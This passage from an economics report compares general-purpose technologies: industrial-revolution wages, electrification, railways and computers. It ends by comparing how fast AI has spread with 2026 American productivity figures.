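In separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms, those that adopted more AI between 2012 and 2017 also had falling sales, profits and TFP. But among firms still operating in 2021, those that had used AI in 2017 had faster growth in employment, sales and labour productivity over those four years. The J-curve predicts this pattern, but the economists do not know when each firm adopted AI or when, if ever, its gains exceeded its losses. They also observe later growth only among survivors. If AI drove the worst-hit adopters out of business, the survivors could look successful even if the average adopter lost.

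McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". Factories that used more AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older factories also abandoned management practices that had worked well, and this accounted for roughly half of their TFP losses. In the furniture example, true productivity never fell, because the workers were producing a useful design. Many of these factories seem to have actually become less productive, so adding unrecorded investment to the accounts would remove only part of the measured loss.

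## Who gained first, and who lost?

During Britain's industrial revolution, output per worker rose for decades before most workers could buy much more with their pay. Economic historians disagree about whether factory owners kept the gains from the extra output as profit or customers received much of them through lower prices. When electricity spread through American factories, wages were rising, and the losers were mostly particular groups, such as craftsmen whose manual skills employers needed less.

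### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*, and estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, and capital owners' share of national income rose from about 20 to over 40 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

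Allen's explanation is that the new technology made capital scarce. Suppose a town has 100 weavers and 100 looms, and an improvement lets each weaver run two looms. The town now has work for only 50 weavers, so all 100 compete for jobs and the loom owners take the gain. If the owners put part of their profits into new looms until there are 200, there is work for all 100 weavers again. Each weaver now makes twice as much cloth as before, and wages can rise.

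Employers in the example cannot use more weavers in place of looms. Allen estimates that real employers could substitute between labour and capital only slightly. If labour had become 10 percent more expensive relative to capital, they would have used only about 2 percent more capital per worker. Much of the capital was housing and other urban construction, which each new city worker needed whatever his wage. Most trades also had little choice of equipment.

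The shortage of capital ended because capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

Allen tested this account with a mathematical model. He set it to match the shares of national income that went to workers, capitalists and landlords in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the pause in between. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. Allen treats the Napoleonic Wars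 and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846, as incidental. The model fits without them, but that does not prove that expensive bread had little effect on real wages.

### Did employers keep the difference?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, replied that workers' purchasing power could lag behind productivity without employers taking a larger share. Suppose a worker makes 100 yards of cloth a year, which sell for 100 shillings, and earns 50. New machines double his output, but competition halves the price of cloth, so his cloth still sells for 100 shillings and he still earns 50. His employer still pays half of the firm's revenue in wages, but if the worker spends his pay on bread and rent, and their prices have not changed, he is no better off. The gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

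Economists measure what workers could buy by dividing their pay by an index of consumer prices. Crafts argues that they should use the GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of everything the country produces, to measure labour's share of national income. Allen had no annual deflator for the period and used consumer prices. By 2020 there were new annual estimates of both GDP and its deflator, which Crafts combined with the money-wage series Allen had used.

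| Year | Output per worker | Wages, consumer prices | Wages, GDP deflator | Labour's share, Crafts | Labour's share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% | 49% |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 | 65% | 47% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% | 44% |

The length of the pause depends on the price index. Adjusted for consumer prices, wages fell well behind output per worker only after 1820 and had nearly caught up by 1850. Adjusted with the GDP deflator, they lagged in the late eighteenth century but had caught up by 1830. The start date also matters. With the deflator, wages grew slightly less than output per worker from 1770 to 1840 (40 percent against 44) but slightly more from 1780 to 1840 (44 percent against 38). Crafts also finds that Allen's sources imply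 a smaller gap for 1780–1840 than Allen published, with output per worker rising by 39 percent and real wages by 18 percent.

In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860. Landlords bore the loss, as their share dropped from 22 to 8.5 percent.

Allen also calculated labour's share entirely in money, without any price index, and found that it fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. That calculation relied on older estimates of national income, so the dispute is about the size of the economy in 1801 as well as the choice of price index. Allen later used tables of each social class's income, drawn up at the time, and put labour's share at 57 percent in both 1798 and 1846, which supports Crafts on this point.

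The wage figures are uncertain as well. Humphries and Weisdorf (*Unreal wages?*, 2019) used the pay of workers hired by the year and concluded that estimates based on day wages had understated incomes during the industrial revolution. According to Crafts, their series rises by 35 percent between 1780 and 1840. But Humphries and Weisdorf attribute much of the long-run growth in incomes to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more days. The loss of free time offset part of what families gained from this extra income.

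Even on Crafts's figures, a worker's pay bought only 14 percent more in 1830 than in 1770. He attributes this mainly to slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population. Population growth rose from about 0.4 percent a year before 1770 to 1.1 percent over the next 50 years. By his estimate, the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25 percent in earlier times, so on this view technology kept wages from falling. Crafts and Mills (2022) also hold population growth largely responsible for the slow rise in wages, as do Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021).

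*Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) concludes that the industrial revolution is not a template for a general-purpose technology that does great harm to workers' living standards. Steam is an especially poor example because it added almost nothing to productivity until 1830, by which time most of the period of slow wage growth was over.

His argument is about averages, and he accepts that machines ruined some workers. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first created so much work for handloom weavers that their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then destroyed the trade, with pay back to 75 pence by 1830 and only 43,000 weavers left in 1850. Threshing machines also took away the winter earnings of many farm labourers, who rioted in the early 1830s.

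Other occupations grew at the same time. The share of families in the lower middle class rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. But a 50-year-old weaver could not easily become a clerk, so the new jobs did not necessarily help those who had lost the old ones.

### From farms to factories

Electrification changed the work that American men did. Between 1910 and 1940, the share of working men who were farmers fell from 23.6 to 12.3 percent, while the share who were operatives, mostly semi-skilled factory workers, rose from 11.8 to 18.3 percent. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much of this shift was due to high-voltage power lines, which hardly existed in 1910.

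Utilities built lines where they expected customers, so places with more lines might have industrialised anyway. To get around this, the economists used each county's hydroelectric potential, which is the amount of electricity that dams within 50 miles of its centre could generate given the slope of the land and the flow of the rivers. Coal could travel by rail to a power station in any city, but hydropower from remote valleys was of little use until high-voltage lines could carry it. Counties with more potential therefore tended to get more lines and cheaper electricity because of their geography.

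Gaggl and colleagues compared 2,932 counties and estimate that the new power lines raised the share of operatives in the average county by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.9 points. These changes equal 54 percent of the national rise in operatives and 26 percent of the national fall in farmers. Most of the effect came from rural counties, where factories opened in places that had depended mainly on farming.

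A weakness of the method is that counties with more hydroelectric potential already led in manufacturing in 1910, when operatives made up 9.1 percent of working men in the quarter of counties with the most potential and 3.9 percent in the quarter with the least. The economists adjust for these starting shares, but the counties with an early lead may also have been growing faster. The national percentages also rest on the assumption that factories near the new lines did not take many jobs from factories elsewhere.

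These results seem to conflict with those of Lewis and Severnini, who found that electricity kept people on farms between 1930 and 1960. Timing probably explains the difference. Factories got electricity first, which drew men away from farming, and only a third of farms had it by 1940.

It is less certain that the men who moved were better off. Gaggl and colleagues, who studied only men, could not compare a new operative's pay with his earlier pay because the census did not ask about wages until 1940.

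### Craftsmen, clerks and immigrants

Craftsmen could end up worse off in the same factory jobs that improved farm labourers' prospects. Before electrification, many manufacturers relied on skilled men who could make a product from start to finish. *Taking technology to task* (Gray, 2013) classified American manufacturing jobs between 1880 and 1940 by the tasks they involved. Electrification was associated with more demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones, and with less demand for jobs that required dexterity. Those jobs were in the middle of the skill range, so workers at both ends gained at the expense of those in between. Gray calls this a "hollowing out" and compares it to the effect of computers. Her estimates are correlations, so other changes in the same industries may explain part of the pattern. But the estimates agree with the fall in craftsmen's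 share of jobs that Fiszbein and colleagues found near hydroelectric dams.

Immigrants were among those who gained. *The Social Consequences of Technological Change* (Benetti, 2026) compared the same manufacturing industries in counties that got electricity at different times between 1900 and 1940. Electrification raised the immigrant share of an industry's workers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the US-born White share by the same amount. Immigrants from southern and eastern Europe gained the most. The US-born Black share did not change noticeably.

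A group's share of jobs can fall even as the number of jobs it holds rises. If a factory grows from 100 workers to 150 and the share of its workers who are White and born in the United States falls from 74 to 72.4 percent, it still employs about 35 more of them. Benetti's figures therefore do not show that immigrants pushed other workers out.

Electrification also reduced ethnic segregation between occupations within industries. Benetti measured this segregation on a scale from 0, where every occupation has the same mix of groups as its industry, to 1, where each occupation contains only one group. Electrification lowered it by 0.035, about a fifth of the average in places without electricity. Manufacturing workers also came to live in less segregated neighbourhoods. Benetti suggests that once each worker had his own machine and a fixed place, he needed less skill and had less need to share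 a language with the people beside him. The census does not record how factories organised their work, but segregation fell most in industries that had used a lot of energy and had large plants, where there was more to reorganise.

### Technological unemployment in the 1930s

John Maynard Keynes gave the fear of machines its modern name, "technological unemployment", in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He defined it as unemployment that occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary, but others were less sure as the Depression went on. In 1935 the United States government set up a research project to study how new industrial methods were affecting jobs, and in 1940 President Roosevelt told Congress that the country had still not found work for all the workers that efficient industry no longer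 needed.

The worry had some basis, because American factories needed fewer hours of work in the 1920s even as their output surged. But unemployment was only about 3 percent in 1929, at the end of that surge. It reached about 25 percent in 1933, after banks had failed and spending had collapsed, and fell below 2 percent during the Second World War, even though factories kept their machines. Given this timing, a lack of demand explains the mass unemployment much better than electrification does.

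In *The Medium Is the Measure*, Alexopoulos and Cohen (2016) studied American inventions and employment between 1909 and 1949. According to Gaggl and colleagues, they found that employment tended to rise after new electrical technologies appeared, both in manufacturing and in the economy as a whole.

Some people lost their work to machines for good. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the next generation of young women was just as likely to have a job, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years later, women who were already operators when the switches arrived were more likely to have a worse-paid job or none.

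### What decided who shared in the gains

Displaced workers did best where employers needed people for new kinds of work. Schooling then determined who could take the better new jobs. But schooling made little difference in Britain's industrial revolution, where Allen finds that it hardly grew and that pay in skilled occupations did not rise relative to others. Employers in electrified factories and their offices wanted people who could write and calculate, which favoured the growing number of young Americans who had been to high school.

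Competition among firms determined how much of the gain reached customers. British cotton manufacturers competed so hard that they passed much of their gain on to customers through lower prices. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of Britain's exports fell by 44 percent relative to the price of its imports. American firms with fewer rivals may have kept more of the gain from electricity as profit, and labour's share of output fell in electrified factories even where pay rose.

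Workers could also demand a larger share of the gains. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, compared about 2,500 Swedish parishes as the power grid spread between 1900 and 1920. They used distance from large hydroelectric stations to separate the effect of electricity from the effect of local growth. Strikes became more common after electrification. Most were in industries that were hiring, and strikers tended to demand better terms rather than resist cuts. Electricity seems to have strengthened workers' bargaining position, since an employer with orders to fill and few spare workers loses more from a strike.

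In their history of technology, *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only if employers have a reason to want more workers and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Employers' need for workers depends on whether they use new technology to create tasks for people or only to replace them. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers began to share in industrial growth after the middle of the nineteenth century because railways and new industries created jobs, and because unions, factory laws and a wider right to vote weakened employers' power. They regard shared prosperity as a political achievement because people choose how to use technology and who has a say in it.

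The timing of British wage growth is a problem for the political part of this argument. By Allen's estimate, real wages were already growing by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, but many working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Allen's model produces the upturn in wages from saving and investment, without any change in workers' power. If Crafts is right that labour's share of income hardly fell, there was also much less for political reform to correct.

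Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that politics began to help workers before they could vote. Parliament made food cheaper by repealing the Corn Laws in 1846, and in 1847 it limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. The Swedish strikes suggest that the economic and political explanations are hard to separate, since workers gained power partly because employers needed more of them. The political explanation is strongest for the shorter working day, because Allen's model leaves out working hours and mill owners had fought the ten-hour limit for years.

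## How have verdicts on these technologies changed with hindsight?

Historians once believed that the American economy could not have grown as it did without railways. In the 1960s Robert Fogel estimated that railways had added only a few percent to national income, and recent estimates range from about 3 percent to more than a quarter. Opinions of electricity and computers have shifted too. Some of these changes came from new data, and others from new assumptions about what people would have done without the technology. Verdicts also depend on the end date chosen, so an economist who judged computers in 1990, 2004 or 2015 could have reached a different conclusion each time.

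### Could the United States have done without railways?

Fogel (1962) set out the case for the railways before questioning it in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*. Chicago had overtaken St. Louis because it had better rail connections. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats. The economist W. W. Rostow had called the railways' influence "decisive" in starting sustained growth in the United States. According to a later review essay by the economic historian Lance Davis, few in the field doubted this before 1960, and Fogel began his research expecting to confirm it.

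Fogel objected that winning traffic proves only that railways were cheaper, not how much cheaper. If a train and a canal boat offer the same service and the train costs 1 percent less, shippers will all choose the train but save only 1 percent.

He therefore calculated the social saving from railways, here the extra cost of moving the farm goods of 1890 by water and wagon. In his 1964 book he did this in two parts:

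- *Long-distance trade, from the main Midwestern markets to about 90 cities in the East and South.* Boats were slow and canals froze in winter, so Fogel added the cost of delays and lost cargoes to the water rates. Railways still saved at most $73 million a year.
- *Local trade, from farms to the Midwestern markets.* Without railways, many farmers would have needed horse-drawn wagons, which cost far more than boats. Fogel assumed that farmers more than 40 miles from navigable water would have abandoned their land, which earned $154 million a year. Those closer to water would have paid up to $94 million more for transport.

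The total is $321 million, or 2.7 percent of a national product of $12 billion. When Fogel extended the calculation to all freight, though not to passengers, the loss was at most 4.7 percent. He also planned 37 extra canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that Americans might have built instead, and estimated that they would have reduced the loss in local trade by about 30 percent.

Davis sums up the result as a three-month delay, meaning Americans would have reached the income of January 1890 only by the end of March. That seems too short, because even at 4 percent annual growth, output would have taken about eight months to make up a 2.7 percent loss.

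Rostow had also argued that railways created modern industry by buying its products. Fogel found that railways accounted for only 17 percent of the change in iron output in the two decades before the Civil War. Davis cites a similar finding by the economic historian Douglass North, who calculated that making stoves added as much value in 1860 as making iron rails.

Fogel's critics disagreed about whether his figure was too high or too low. Fogel assumed that farmers would have shipped just as much at higher prices. Leunig reports that a more realistic assumption reduces the saving on farm goods by 28 percent. But Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport had allowed other firms to grow and cut their costs, and that the full benefit could be ten times Fogel's estimate. David gave no examples of such firms, but Leunig suggests the retailer Sears, whose 1897 catalogue offered perhaps 40,000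 products and depended on fast, reliable delivery.

### Why newer methods give larger answers

Donaldson and Hornbeck had digital maps and county records that Fogel lacked. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used these routes to measure each county's "market access". A county has high market access when it can trade cheaply with places where many people live, so a new line in Ohio could help a farmer in Iowa. Between 1870 and 1890, farmland gained most value where market access improved most. From this, they estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent. Income from farmland was about 5.35 percent of national product, so the yearly loss would have been about 3.2 percent of national product.

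This is close to Fogel's 2.7 percent, but he meant his figure as an upper limit, while Donaldson and Hornbeck's is a best estimate for farming alone. Their method could not have produced a loss above 5.35 percent, however much factories depended on railways. They also found canals to be a poorer substitute for railways than Fogel had. In their 2013 working paper, the extra canals Fogel proposed offset only 13 percent of the loss. Railway lines ran much closer together than canals could have, so more farmers had a short wagon journey.

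In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) studied manufacturing and estimated much larger gains from railways. Suppose a flour mill spends 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of flour it sells, which was about the average for American manufacturers. The mill may be small because its owner cannot borrow, or because he limits output to keep prices high. If a railway leads him to produce another $1,000 worth of flour at the same unit cost, his costs rise by $800 and the economy gains $200, in addition to any saving on freight. Fogel's method misses this $200 because he counted only transport costs and lost farmland, while Donaldson and Hornbeck's misses it because the money does not go to landowners.

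| Estimate | What it counts | Loss without railways in 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra transport costs and abandoned farmland | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower farmland values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Lost value of output above its cost | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | Lost value of output above its cost | 26.7% |

The losses Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate are in addition to the direct losses Fogel measured, so even their smaller estimate implies a total loss of about 8 percent, three times Fogel's figure.

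The estimated loss is 5.5 or 26.7 percent, depending on what would have happened to the population. The 5.5 percent estimate assumes the population would have stayed the same. People would then have crowded into the areas near rivers and canals, and workers' welfare would have fallen by about a third, so the smaller loss comes with greater harm to workers. The 26.7 percent estimate assumes workers would have been as well off as they actually were, which would have required a population 66 percent smaller. Much of that loss is output lost because fewer people would have lived in the United States, and it does not count what the missing immigrants would have produced elsewhere. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between these extremes, and they estimate a loss of 14 percent with a population one-third smaller.

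Their figures also depend on the assumption that farming had the same gap between costs and revenue as manufacturing. If the gap existed only in manufacturing, the estimated loss would fall from 26.7 percent to 16.5 percent. But even the lower estimates weaken Fogel's claim to have found an upper limit. He reasoned that people would have adapted to expensive transport by shipping less, which would have reduced the loss. Hornbeck and Rotemberg reply that shipping less would itself have been costly, because businesses that were already too small would have shrunk further.

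### What did people expect from electricity?

In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* published "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years", a set of forecasts that the writer John Elfreth Watkins had collected from scientists and other scholars. Some proved very accurate, including the predictions that people would telephone wirelessly from a ship in the Atlantic to a house in Chicago and that screens would show events happening thousands of miles away.

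Watkins also expected electric stoves, mixers and dishwashers, but he thought they would be used in large central kitchens that would deliver hot meals to people's homes and collect the dirty dishes. Manufacturers instead sold small machines to households, so families continued to do most of their own cooking and washing-up.

He was half right about coal as well. He predicted that nobody would heat a house or cook with it, because electricity from rivers and tides would be cheaper. American households did largely stop burning coal, but power stations burned it to make their electricity. In 2000 coal still generated about half of the country's electricity, and dams generated less than a tenth. He also predicted that electric ships would cross from New York to Liverpool in two days, and that farmers would run currents through the soil to enlarge their vegetables and kill weeds. Neither has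 happened.

Engineers who wrote about factories were more accurate. F. B. Crocker's 1901 estimate of the gains from electric driving was close to what Damron found for North Carolina's factories outside textiles, though too high for its cotton mills. But reports of successful conversions gave little indication of how long most manufacturers would take to convert.

By the 1920s some forecasters expected electricity to change society as well as production. In 1923 Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's best-known engineer, predicted that electricity would cut the working day to four hours within a century. In 2023 Americans with full-time jobs still worked about eight hours a day. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, hoped that long-distance power lines would move industry out of the cities and revive country life. The lines did bring factories to rural counties, but at first those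 factories drew men away from farming. Electricity helped to keep people on farms only later.

Power companies made the opposite mistake about the countryside, where they expected little demand.

The verdict on electricity's economic effects depends partly on which end year is chosen. In 1933, with a quarter of American workers unemployed, few people would have called the period a success for technology. Alexander Field compares 1929 with 1941 instead. In the History News Network interview *Alexander J. Field*, he says the economy produced almost 40 percent more in 1941, with virtually no increase in hours worked or private capital. That is growth of nearly 3 percent a year. Because output was high in both years, he avoids counting the recovery from the slump as technical progress.

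Electricity explains only part of this growth. Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* names the completion of factory electrification as one of three main causes. Another was industrial research, whose staff grew from 6,274 people in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933, in the middle of the Depression. Economists have also become more cautious because of data from other countries. Ristuccia and Solomou found no general boost from electricity across five countries.

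### Solow's remark and the years after

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth stayed slow for years afterwards. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts annual growth in American labour productivity at about 3.1 percent in 1950–1972, 1.3 percent in 1972–1988 and 0.8 percent in 1988–1996.

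Economists disagreed about the cause. Some thought the statistics missed the gains. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, which still made up a small part of business equipment. David had argued since 1989 that the gains would come, but only after a long and costly reorganisation like the one that followed the electric motor.

Policymakers faced the same uncertainty. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress in July 1996 that computers and communications had fundamentally changed the American economy. In 1997 the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt warned that the difficult transition might continue, with new problems replacing old ones.

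Economists now date the surge in productivity growth from about 1995, but they were slow to recognise it. In January 2000 David wrote that most academic optimists were still waiting to see whether the improvement would last. He considered himself a "cautious optimist" and expected TFP growth to recover strongly if companies and governments coordinated new technology with training and reorganisation, but he warned that markets would not guarantee it.

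Labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004, so David was right about the direction, and he held his view when the statistics were against it. But he gave no date or size for the resurgence and acknowledged that it might not come, so almost no outcome could have proved him wrong. The comparison with electricity did not supply a date either, because a 40-year lag would have put the resurgence in the mid-1980s if counted from the first electronic computers and around 2011 if counted from the microprocessor.

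His explanation also fits only part of what happened. Crafts cites evidence that firms made delayed gains after reorganising work around computers, and that industries that used computers heavily contributed most to the faster growth of the late 1990s. But progress in making computers had also sped up, and businesses were buying many more of them. Neither change depended on the firms that used computers reorganising their work.

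The surge was also brief. Growth fell to 1.3 percent a year in 2005–2015, about the same as in 1972–1988. By contrast, TFP in American manufacturing still grew by nearly 2 percent a year after the 1920s, much faster than before that decade's surge. The computer figures cover the whole economy and the electricity figures only manufacturing, but together they suggest that electricity was a poor guide to how long the gains from computers would last.

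Labour productivity grew by about 2 percent a year on average from 1995 to 2015. That was faster than in the two decades before, but well below the rate of the 1950s and 1960s, when few firms had a computer. An economist with data only up to 2004 could have judged David's forecast a great success.

### Does history need the category?

Field doubts that economic historians need the idea of a general-purpose technology. In passages that Bekar and colleagues quote, he asks whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to support general lessons. He also thinks some theorists misread the history by treating the dynamo as the decisive invention in electric power. Engineers had been developing dynamos for decades, and he credits the steam turbine with making commercial power possible.

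Bekar and colleagues reply that every useful category ignores some differences. Economists group firms into monopolies and competitive businesses, even though no two firms work the same way internally, because the grouping helps explain how firms behave. They also argue that electricity was a growing body of knowledge about how to generate, transmit and use current, not a single machine, so historians do not have to choose one decisive invention.

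The case for using "general-purpose technology" as a category is stronger for building theories than for making forecasts based on past cases. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* notes that research has focused on what these technologies share, even though they do different things, such as supplying power (steam) or making communication easier (the internet). It adds that economic models offer little insight into when the next one will arrive.

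Bekar and colleagues' requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes is also open to dispute. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, object that nearly every such technology has some, and note that gas companies competed with electricity companies for household customers in the 1930s. They add that economists often lack a suitable account of what the economy would have looked like without the technology, the same problem over which Fogel and his successors disagree.

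Another problem is that historians chose steam, electricity and computers after these had succeeded. Suppose ten new technologies each show little effect on productivity for 30 years, and three then produce a surge. Someone who studies only those three will conclude that a slow start leads to a surge, although the other seven never produced one. Histories of public trust can mislead in the same way if they leave out technologies that people rejected.

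Nuclear power and hydrogen fuel cells are candidates for the missing cases. David recalls that the atomic age began with promises of power "too cheap to meter". Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the traits of a general-purpose technology but have not become efficient enough to spread through the economy.

Their definition avoids part of the problem because it does not require a technology to have raised productivity. It still requires wide use, which nobody can confirm when a technology is new. The three famous cases can therefore help explain how widely used technologies produce benefits, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely a promising technology is to become widely used.

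To estimate that, historians would need lists of candidates drawn up before the results were known. Some early judgements exist, including works from 1996 and 1997 that Bekar and colleagues cite as evidence that people recognised the potential of nanotechnology and biotechnology early. But they also note that computers and the internet, which inventors had developed for specific uses, unexpectedly became general-purpose technologies. Early lists could therefore include technologies that later failed and still miss some of the most important successes.

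## Is AI spreading and paying off faster than electricity did?

AI has reached workers and households much faster than electricity did, and about as fast as the internet did. It is too early to say whether AI is also paying off faster. Most firms use it lightly or not at all, and the rise in American productivity growth since 2023 probably has other causes. But the large gains from electricity also came long after people began using it. Forecasts of AI's effect range from almost no extra growth to an economy that doubles in size every five years.

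### Four technologies on one clock

A fair comparison of speed has to measure each technology from the same kind of event. Esposito and Zhang (2026) tried to do this in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. Both economists work for micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. As breakthroughs, they chose Edison's lamp and his Pearl Street power station in New York (1879–82), the microprocessor (1971), and AlexNet (2012), a program that recognised objects in photographs much better than earlier programs. As the "first usable product", they chose the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo (1896), the first mass-market personal computers (1977), the commercial internet (1995), and GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI's text-writing model. For computers and AI, they also chose a product that became the mass standard, the IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (November 2022).

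These adoption times are measured from each technology's first usable product. After seven years, 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work, and after 16 years, 46 percent did. The internet reached 42 percent in six years. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, reached 33 percent of workers in mid-2024 and 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, about seven years after GPT-2. At home, 39 to 45 percent of adults were using it after five or six years. Internet access took five years to reach a similar share of households, while home computers took 22 years and electricity took 26.

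Niagara is a questionable starting point for electricity. Pearl Street was selling current in 1882, and the textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, was running on electric motors two years before the Niagara line opened. If we count from 1882, electricity took 40 years to reach those homes. The earlier date also undermines Esposito and Zhang's claim that the wait between breakthrough and product has become shorter, because they get a 14-year wait for electricity only by not counting Pearl Street's current as a product.

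GPT-2 is just as questionable a starting point. Its text soon became incoherent, and OpenAI at first withheld the full version, so hardly anyone could have used it for work in February 2019. By contrast, anyone with enough money could buy a personal computer in 1977. The closest equivalent for AI is ChatGPT, and generative AI reached 45 percent of workers only three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

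The table shows how many years each technology took on the different clocks.

| Level of use | From the breakthrough | From the first usable product | From the mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: half of factory power (1919) | 37–40 | 23 | none named |
| Computers: 46 percent of workers (1993) | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet: 42 percent of workers (2001) | none named | 6 | none named |
| Generative AI: 45 percent of workers (2026) | 13–14 | 7 | 3–4 |

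AI is ahead of electricity and computers in every column where we can compare them. Its lead over computers nearly disappears only if we count AI from its breakthrough and computers from their first product. Whether AI is ahead of the internet depends on which date we count from.

But the electricity row measures horsepower, while the others count people. Someone who asks a chatbot to write one email a week may count as an AI user, whereas a factory with one small motor added almost nothing to electricity's share of power. Counting factories with any electric motor would be fairer. Among Damron's cotton mills, the share with one took about two decades to rise from 5 to 83 percent, so even by this easier standard electricity spread more slowly than AI has among workers. One reason is that AI reaches people through computers and networks they already have, while electricity needed a new line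 to every building.

### How much do firms use AI?

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers have. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7 percent used it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10 percent in October 2025. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the share was 17 percent at first and 24 percent 11 months later, in October 2026. About a third of the rise since 2023 therefore coincided with the change of wording.

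In these figures, a firm with one occasional user counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. Large firms also tend to use AI more than small ones, so more than 24 percent of employees probably work for a firm that uses it. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found adoption "widespread but shallow". Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms are not using AI very intensively, if at all.

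The executives reported that AI had made their firms more productive, mostly by helping them innovate and attract customers and less by cutting costs. But the gains Baslandze and colleagues could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. The economists attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that gains take time to show up in output (Fortune, 2026). The executives may also have overestimated the gains, since they had chosen to buy the technology.

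Most of these firms rent AI from the companies that develop it and add little capital of their own, according to a column about the survey from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Renting saves a firm the cost of a data centre, much as buying electricity from a utility saved small manufacturers the cost of a power plant, but the firm still has to do the work of reorganising.

### Does a falling price speed things up?

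AI is also getting cheaper much faster than electricity did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. Edquist's price index for Swedish electric motors fell by 4.8 percent a year in the 1920s. At that rate, a 13-fold fall would take about 52 years. In Nordhaus's figures, the price of light, measured in the working time needed to buy it, fell 13-fold about every 32 years between 1900 and 1992. Part of that fall came from better bulbs and higher wages, so the price of electricity fell more slowly.

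The estimated 13-fold annual fall in price is for AI of a fixed quality. Many firms want the newest models, so their bills have not fallen by that much. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips, and that software prices have also risen.

A lower price may also matter less than it seems. Power was a small part of a manufacturer's costs, so cheaper electricity alone saved factories little. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, makes a similar distinction between the price of running a model and the cost of fitting it into a firm's systems. The second cost is often high, and nobody measures it well. A firm that must spend $1 million on new procedures before AI is useful will care little whether its yearly AI bill is $50,000 or $4,000.

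### American productivity to late 2026

Headline US productivity growth looks strong. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), though by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Quarterly figures are erratic, however, and the rise over the full year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

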